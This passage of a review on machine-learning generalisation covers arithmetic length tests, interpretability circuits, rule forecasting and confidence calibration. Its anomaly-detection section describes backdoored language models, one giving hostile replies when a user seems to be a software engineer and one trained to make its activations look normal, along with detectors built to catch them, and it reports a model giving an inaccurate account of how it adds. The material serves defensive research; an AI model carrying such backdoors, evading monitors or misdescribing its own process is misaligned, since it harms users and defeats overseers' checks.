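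More examples can greatly improve accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network on these puzzles alone. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. With 24, it outperformed all of the large models, which had only three.

### What extends the range

Failures beyond the training range depend partly on how a system represents its input. Barman and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They compared ordinary text with two aids: extra numerical features for each number, and an "Abacus" scheme that marks each digit's column. The table shows the percentage of sums the model got exactly right.

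| Input | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Numerical features | 98.50 | 73.40 | 10.35 |
| Abacus scheme | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

The Abacus scheme makes it easier for the model to tell which digits belong together, but contains no instructions for carrying. With it, the model's accuracy on sums of 23–24 digits rose from zero to about a third. The zeros in the first row therefore don't show that Transformers cannot add longer numbers, though accuracy still falls quickly even with the aids.

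Written steps can help even more. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B rules made of up to five operations, such as doubling and then subtracting. The model could do almost all the individual calculations, but it was right 27.5% of the time when it gave only the final result and 97.2% when it also wrote the intermediate results. Qwen3-32B wrote mostly incorrect steps when prompted with the recursive addition rule, yet the prompt still raised its accuracy on 35-digit sums to 39%, compared with 26% for direct answers and 14% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

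How much tools help depends on what makes the task hard. In Beger and colleagues' tests, letting o3 run programs raised its accuracy on puzzles shown as images from 5.6% to 29.2%, because it could use software to read the grids. On puzzles given as numbers, running programs made no real difference (77.1% without them and 75.6% with them).

Most of the studies that report failures used small open models without tools. Barman and colleagues' models had at most 70 billion parameters, and Tong and colleagues' had only eight layers. Beger and colleagues tested leading commercial models, as did Nezhurina and colleagues, but those models date from 2023 to 2025, and progress since then has been fast. Qwen3-32B, the strongest model in several of Barman and colleagues' experiments, solved 10.5% of Mondorf and colleagues' puzzle grids, while its somewhat smaller successor solved 63.5%.

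ARC-AGI-3, a harder test of finding rules, is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them, but leading models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026. Scores on other puzzles have risen quickly, so that figure doesn't indicate how later models will do.

A score on such games also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Using the same harness for every developer's model makes the comparison fair, but a developer may get a higher score with a harness adapted to its own model. Anyone who relies on such a score should check that they will use the same harness.

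A high score would be strong evidence that a learned system can work out unfamiliar rules. It would be weaker evidence of which rules the system had worked out, because a score measures success in the games, not the reasons for it. Beger and colleagues' question about intended and unintended rules would remain open.

### What a good test needs

To count a system's errors, a tester needs a specification of the rule that does not depend on the system's answers. Arithmetic has one, and so do Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, since a program generates the correct grid for every input. A returns policy is harder to test because people must first agree on what the policy and the law require in each case, including the torn shirt.

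The test should also include cases at several known distances from the training data. Lucie-7B's results at 30, 32 and 34 digits show how abruptly its accuracy falls, which a single test at 34 digits would not. Distance is easiest to measure when the tester controls the training, as Tong and colleagues did. For a model like Qwen3-32B, the number of digits is only a proxy for distance, because outsiders don't know how many 35-digit sums it trained on. Length is also only one kind of distance, and a model that handles long inputs may still fail on a new combination of short ones.

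Finally, the tester should check the steps as well as the answer. In recursive addition, a program can check them automatically, and doing so revealed a problem that 90% accuracy had concealed. But the model still reached the right sum after writing incorrect steps, and writing correct ones would not have proved that it used them. When a system answers directly, without writing steps, researchers have to examine the network itself to find out how it reached its answer.

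## What do the internals show about the rule a network will follow?

Anyone who has a network's parameters can record every number it computes while producing an answer. Even a medium-sized language model computes hundreds of thousands of these numbers for each token, so the hard part is working out what they do. If researchers could find the procedure a network uses, they could check whether it still works on a 33-digit sum before anyone relies on the network to compute one.

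### How researchers find a circuit

Each layer of a network contains many neurons. A neuron combines its inputs into one number, called its activation. A circuit is the set of parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. To find a circuit, researchers run many inputs through the network and look for activations that vary with some quantity, such as the last digit of a sum.

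An activation that varies with the last digit of an input is only a candidate for part of the network's rule, because the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers test it by intervening. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. They picked out neurons whose activations depended on the last digits of the numbers being added. They then gave the model 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the neurons produce only the last digit, the answer should become 573, and it did.

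Researchers can also test a whole circuit at once. In a knockout test, they replace the circuit's activations with averages over many inputs. If the answers then go wrong, the network needed the circuit. In a keep-only test, they replace all the other activations instead, and if the answers stay right, the circuit was enough to produce them. A knockout that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job.

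### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out a complete circuit in a single-layer Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually got almost all of the others right too.

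They found that the network places each number a on a circle by representing it as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers in the way that these identities describe:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

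A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. For k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the wrong ones. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the computation at these five frequencies, the network performed worse, but removing the other frequencies did not hurt its performance.

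This explains why the network can add pairs that it never saw in training. Each number appeared in dozens of training pairs, which was enough to place it on the circle, and the formula works for any two numbers on the circle. But the network looks up a learned list of values for each symbol, and training never adjusted the list for an unused symbol to hold the right sines and cosines. If someone added "XII" to the network's vocabulary after training, the network could not add it to anything, even though its addition circuit would be intact.

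We can therefore use the circuit to predict where the network will generalise and where it won't. Nobody needs that prediction here, because a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in moments, but it would be far more valuable for ordinary addition, where nobody can test every sum.

### How language models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argued that larger language models rely on something less tidy, a "bag of heuristics" made up of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result. Suppose that for 347 + 231, one neuron raises the scores of results from 570 to 579, another raises the scores of even results, and a third raises the scores of results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each pattern is crude, but 578 is the only result that fits all three.

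If this is how a model adds, its success on familiar sums is weak evidence that it will correctly add numbers of another size, because a neuron that responds to results from 570 to 579 doesn't help when the result is 5,780.

Baeumel and colleagues replied that such heuristics may be parts of a more orderly system, in which separate circuits each produce one digit. Whether a number is even and its remainder when divided by 5 depend only on its last digit, while whether a three-digit number is at least 900 depends only on its first. Among the neurons most specific to each digit position, they found one in the last-digit circuit that responded to even results and one in the hundreds circuit that responded to results from 900 to 999. They describe this as a small, preliminary check. A neuron that responded to the remainder on division by 3 would fit their account less well, because that remainder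 depends on every digit.

Their main evidence is the patching experiment, and its results were mixed. They tried it on 200 pairs of sums at a time, in three models that treat a three-digit number as a single token. Patching changed only the intended digit of the answer in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 51% for the last digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The circuits were also large, including about 60% of the neurons in the average layer examined.

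These experiments avoided carrying, the part of addition in which one digit affects the next. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues patched in last-digit activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The patch favoured 572, which has only the new last digit, over 582, which also includes the carry. They conclude that other parts of the network probably handle carries.

A full set of digit circuits would not make a model good at adding long numbers, because the circuits for the three positions consist largely of different neurons, although the operation is the same in each. This resembles He and Wu's position learner, which could go wrong at the first new position. Training such a model on the hundreds digit may not help it at all with the thousands digit.

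A calculation can also be new in its wording. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. Llama-3-8B, for example, got 75.4% of multiplications right as symbols, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems. For each form, the researchers ranked neurons by how much patching them affected the probability of the right answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. Knocking out these shared neurons quickly degraded the answers, but knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

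Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every form, and that the circuit is in the wrong state when the model fails.

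The repair may instead have worked because the copied activations already contained the answer. The patches covered layers from the sixteenth onwards, and by layer 19 a probe could usually read the answer off the model's internal state. The repair therefore shows that later layers can use what these neurons supply, but not that the model could have worked out the answer from the word problem. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of heuristics in all three forms, although most of the families overlapped.

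### When a model describes its own method

Asking a model how it adds is much easier than tracing its computation, but its answer may be wrong. In the example from the first section, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59, but Anthropic's researchers had traced one path that roughly estimated the sum and another that computed the last digit.

Someone who believed the model's description of its method would expect it to handle long sums better than the traced computation suggests. The traced computation combines an estimate with the last digit. If the estimate is "from 88 to 97", exactly one of those ten numbers ends in 5, so the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. For a five-digit sum, the estimate would still have to be right to within ten, an error of about one part in ten thousand, or the model would need further paths for the middle digits. The school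 method, which the model describes, has no such limit because each extra column is another small addition.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. The researchers say their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

### Forecasting which rule a network will follow

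The studies above explain how networks produce answers that researchers could already check. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict a network's answers on unfamiliar inputs from its internals on familiar ones.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like (()), or neither, like (())). The rules disagree about strings such as ))((, which has equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, and the researchers kept all such strings for the test.

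All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string, but they behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. Most followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule fairly consistently, while a small group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks could not have been using that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gives many wrong answers there. Li and colleagues think the shortcut survived from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

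To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine how much each token draws on the others. They examined how each head distributed its attention at the end of a string, where the network gives its answer. In some heads, attention separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

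Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. One-layer networks never had one and never learned to nest. The link held among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks, so depth alone didn't explain it. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. A head's attention to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted that the model would move that verb to the front, even when another auxiliary came before it.

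Li and colleagues then tested whether the patterns caused the behaviour by forcing all the heads in a bracket network to spread their attention evenly. Some networks had heads that always attended to the positions breaking the nesting rule, and these networks now followed the rule less often. But in most networks with hierarchical heads, the heads attended to rule-breaking positions in some strings and to the other positions in the rest, depending on how the string ended. These networks tended to follow the rule more often once the pattern was removed. The pattern was a good sign that a network had learned the rule, even though it made the network worse at applying it. In the question task, removing the predictive pattern changed almost nothing.

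A pattern can predict a rule without producing it if both result from the same training. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. This matters little for forecasting, but strengthening the pattern to make the network follow the rule more reliably could have the opposite effect.

In the same experiment, spreading the attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Checking a circuit only on ordinary inputs may therefore miss parts that are important in novel cases.

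Li and colleagues could find these links because they had hundreds of similar networks and knew how each behaved on the unfamiliar strings. A company with one language model has no such collection. Also, even in principle, activations on familiar inputs cannot always distinguish networks that will behave differently on unfamiliar ones. He and Wu's position learner and its faulty twin could have identical activations on every string of up to 40 symbols, because they differ only in the parameters that determine what happens at position 41.

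### Comparing circuits across kinds of image

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested a similar idea on image classifiers. If a network uses much the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs, paintings and cartoons, it may be responding to something about dogs that also appears in sketches. There is less reason to expect it to recognise dogs in a new style if it uses a different circuit for each style it already knows.

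Their score compares the network's circuits in two styles. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in the other, treating each circuit as a graph of connected parts. Then

alignment = (average of S_ii) − (average of S_ij for i ≠ j)

The score is high if each class keeps its own circuit across styles and the circuits for different classes stay distinct.

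Banerjee and colleagues applied this to 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. They ranked the classifiers by a score that used only the styles from training, then compared this with their ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The table gives the rank correlation on three sets of images, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

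| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-out images in familiar styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Rival circuit method (CSS), one architecture only | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Circuit alignment clearly did better than comparing activations. The rival method did better still on PACS, but it needs images in the new style, so it can't be used before they exist. Ordinary held-out accuracy was also a fairly good predictor. To be sure of including the best network for cartoons, someone would have had to try the top five networks by circuit alignment or the top seven by held-out accuracy, a small reduction for a much more complicated method.

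There are reasons to wait for a replication. The argument that alignment tracks accuracy in new styles rests on an assumption that Banerjee and colleagues support with these same experiments but do not prove. They also describe measuring each network's accuracy on the missing style, but write in a footnote that the true accuracies came from a public repository. It is unclear how these two accounts fit together.

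Even a perfect ranking would only help someone choose between networks. The highest-ranked combination in one of the comparisons reached 89.4% accuracy on the new style, so about one in ten of its answers was wrong, and its alignment score did not show which ones. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that an individual prediction is correct.

### Extra features on unfamiliar text

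To judge individual inputs, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features, chosen from a list of thousands. Researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable topic or property of the text. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

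z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where z holds the strength of each feature, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and x̂ is the attempt to reconstruct x. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most of z at zero.

Suresh and colleagues reasoned that an unfamiliar input should be hard to describe with the usual few features. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added mistakes to new stories. When every word had one, the autoencoder needed nearly 30% more features to describe the model's activations. They combined the two signs of strangeness, poor reconstruction and the use of rare features, in a single score:

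F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here, s is the typical reconstruction error in training and p_i is how often feature i was active in training. A rare feature has a small p_i, so it adds a lot to the score. The average score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had mistakes. Scores varied widely between individual texts, and the scores of texts with mistakes in a fifth of the words overlapped considerably with those of clean text.

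Larger models also made more errors when the text was misspelt. The researchers added misspellings to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. With 5% of the words misspelt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. More features were active in Llama when more words were misspelt.

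These are averages at each level of misspelling, so they don't show that the questions with the most extra features were the ones Llama got wrong. The size of the disturbance may also be a poor predictor of the harm. GPT-4o mini lost about seven percentage points when the share of misspelt words rose from zero to 5%, but only another six when it rose from 5% to 75%.

Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by adjusting Llama so that its features on faulty speech transcripts looked more like those on clean text. Its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on the clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap shrank by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain seems to have come from something other than better handling of unfamiliar text.

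A researcher's interpretation of a feature may fit every familiar case and still fail in a novel one. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that leads it to choose masculine words. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct, and no training sentence can show which. Goodman's puzzle therefore also applies to the researcher's description of the neuron. The paper also cites a real case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

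### Flagging an unusual process

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require interpreting the network's internals. The user supplies a set of cases in which she believes the network works normally, and a detector flags any later answer that seems to come from a different internal process.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question came with one group of names ("Alice-like") and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it came with another ("Bob-like"). They treated easy questions with Alice-like names as the trusted cases. They then tested whether detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names, mostly by measuring how the models' activations differed from those in the trusted cases.

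Johnston and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Bob-like case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama, even though it also had access to the unlabelled test cases in advance. On Llama, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. Detection was easier on most tasks when each role had just one name, which suggests that the detectors were detecting the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

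Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a different signal. They make many slightly altered copies of the network by nudging its parameters, and record how each change affects its loss, a measure of error, on the trusted cases. For the new input x they do the same, but since nobody knows the right answer, they measure the loss against the original network's own answer ŷ. In its basic form, the score is

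score(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where ℓ is the loss and w runs over the altered parameters. If x and the trusted cases depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should disturb them together and the correlation will be high. A low correlation suggests a different process.

This method suits hidden rules that resemble quus. A rule that affects only rare inputs can stay hidden if it depends largely on parameters that barely affect ordinary cases. Changing those parameters will then alter the network's output on the rare inputs while leaving its outputs on the trusted cases mostly unchanged.

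Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network to respond to a particular trigger. For image classifiers, they used a score that rewards blocking the backdoor and penalises errors on normal images. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their best method that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. These figures use the most favourable threshold for flagging an image, which a user would not know in advance.

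In language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four methods based on activations reached 0.761. Another model was trained to make its activations look normal, and the new method still separated the cases perfectly.

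These results are much better than those of Johnston and colleagues, but the tasks were different. A planted backdoor that produces one fixed reply is a more distinct process than a faulty way of answering questions, and Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary. Their method also takes much more computation than checking activations, and it needs trusted cases in which the process was normal as well as the answer. For example, the 66 correct sums that Qwen3-32B produced after writing wrong steps would be poor trusted cases for detecting departures from the written procedure.

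Even a good detector produces many false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 answers come from an unusual process, and the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It will flag about 59 answers, about 50 of which came from the normal process.

An unusual process can also give the right answer. Johnston and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which the faulty rule of thumb gave the correct answer. Their best detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 on these, almost as high as the 0.964 on questions where the rule gave a wrong answer. It detected the model's Bob-like mode well, whether or not that mode led to a mistake.

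For the shirt shop, this could make the flags misleading. A system that refuses every return of a damaged shirt may refuse the torn one by the same process as its correct refusals, so the detector would miss the mistake. A system that correctly grants the refund because the shirt arrived torn may use a process that appears in none of the trusted cases, so the detector may flag it. The shop could add requests about faulty shirts to the trusted set, but only if somebody had already thought of the exception.

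## How is a system's confidence measured, and what does the number mean?

An anomaly score ranks answers by how unusual the process behind them looks. Someone deciding whether to accept an answer would rather have a probability that it is correct. Researchers estimate this probability from the model's output probabilities, percentages the model writes, agreement among repeated answers or between models, and classifiers applied to activations. These sources measure different things, and they can give different probabilities for the same answer.

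### Output probabilities

The last layer of an image classifier gives each possible label a score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_k into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits for "dog", "cat" and "fox" are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if someone feeds in a photograph of a lorry, the formula still divides all the probability among the three animals.

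A language model's softmax gives probabilities for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly those words, not the probability that the answer is right. A model that would grant a refund every time may split its probability between "Yes, refund her" and "She should get her money back", so each wording gets a lower probability than the decision itself.

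Written reasoning can cause the opposite problem. Once a model has written "so the answer is C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was bad. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which kept the parameters identical. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on.

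### Percentages that a model states

A user can ask a model how sure it is. The model generates its reply, such as "80%", the same way it generates any other text, by predicting one token at a time. The number therefore works as a probability only if training has made it track how often the model is right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On easier questions about science and reading passages, nearly all the models were underconfident.

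These sets differ in much more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a set in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so here, unusually, we know the correct confidence for each individual answer.

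For the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the probability of being right rose by 82. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes too little with difficulty, because confidence that stays near the middle is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

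Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence barely changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence grew almost point for point. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence hardly grew. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability across the five models sold as reasoning models, compared with 0.48 across the other six. Those six also gave their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies.

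The averages cover only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, including just 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. The researchers also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases like "I'm not sure", so the study leaves out some cases in which a model expressed doubt. Newer models may well do better, but users would have to check this for their own model and kind of question.

### Agreement among repeated answers

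Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Scattered answers like these are a good sign that a model is guessing.

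The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. This works for numbers, but for sentences it would count two wordings of one answer as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers that mean the same, usually by checking that each implies the other. If p_g is the share of answers in group g, then

H = −Σ p_g log p_g

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and if all ten have different meanings, H is log 10 ≈ 2.30.

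All the samples come from the same parameters and the same prompt, so they don't provide independent evidence about the right answer. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving one particular wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one. Among 15 samples, the wrong answer will have the majority 99.6% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but they don't correct it. A network that has learned a quus-like rule will apply it every time. A system that refuses every return of a damaged shirt will refuse the torn one in all 15 samples, so its semantic entropy will be zero.

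*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors of this kind, in which 15 samples all had the same wrong meaning. In larger Llama and Qwen models, scattered errors were much rarer, but these stable errors were about as common or slightly more common. Semantic entropy separated scattered errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. For stable errors, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. This failure follows almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The probability of the answer also became a worse guide, with its AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.63. That result is more informative because the definition didn't require it.

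Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more. Althoubi drew eight answers to each problem and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, this is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the share of pairs of wrong answers to a problem that match. With six wrong answers, four "12" and two "15", C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) ≈ 0.47. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, C averaged 0.38 for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning off and 0.51 with it on. C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of questions and two model sizes. When only problems with at least two errors in both modes were counted, nine comparisons had enough problems, and C rose in all nine. The increase was therefore not only due to the reasoning mode failing on different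 problems.

This is a preprint by a single author, and its controlled comparisons cover one family of models. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, so the results don't imply that reasoning makes majority voting worse overall. But the errors that remained were harder to spot from disagreement among the samples.

### Other models and probes

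A different model may not share the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that, among questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models learn from similar text and may pick up the same mistakes. Asking a second model would probably not have helped the customer with the torn shirt, since most of the models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested refused her.

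Researchers can also train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The probe's output measures how closely the activations resemble those that accompanied right answers in the probe's training data.

In Tan and colleagues' study, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected scattered errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.92 and stable errors with an AUROC of 0.79. It did better than any method that needed no training, so the activations contain some evidence of stable errors that sampling misses. Adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answers raised the AUROC for stable errors to 0.87. Probes trained on trivia questions were less accurate on the science questions.

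Probes don't always work this well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a simple linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's final layer and got an AUROC of just 0.55 on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model, questions and probe design all differed, so it is unclear which of them explains the lower score.

### Scoring the numbers

Researchers need answers whose correctness they know to judge any of these sources. A source is calibrated if, for every confidence level q,

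P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q

A calibrated confidence number describes a group of answers. If a calibrated source gives a refusal 80% confidence, then 80% of all the answers it gives that confidence are correct. A different mix of cases could change the percentage that are correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

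ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both. AUROC here compares the confidence of right answers with that of wrong ones, with ties counting as half.

The table shows three systems, A, B and C, that give the same ten answers, six of them right, but with different confidence.

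| Answers | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 6–7 | right | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 25% |
| ECE | | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

For system A, 80% of the answers with 90% confidence are right, as are 40% of those with 50% confidence. Both gaps are 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is

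(4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 5 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.21

To find the AUROC, we can pair each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the same confidence in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 ≈ 0.71.

System B is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. System C ranks the answers exactly as A does, but its reported confidence is far too low. ECE alone would rank B first, and AUROC alone would score A and C equally. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking, and it puts A first, although a single number can't show which fault a system has.

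Real systems can behave like B. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with several methods for improving its confidence. One method produced an apparently excellent ECE of 0.023 on mathematics problems, but an AUROC of 0.508. The model was right 82.8% of the time and seems to have given nearly the same confidence to every answer. Damani and colleagues found the opposite fault in their model's answer probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.72 on the questions used for training, the best of the methods they compared, but an ECE of 0.36.

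### Temperature scaling

A source that ranks answers well but gives the wrong numbers is comparatively easy to repair. Temperature scaling does this for softmax probabilities by dividing every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give "dog" a probability of about 0.94, as before. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, whose exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1. The probability of "dog" falls to 7.39/10.04, or about 0.74. The largest logit stays the largest, so no answer changes. A developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit the outcomes on a set of labelled cases.

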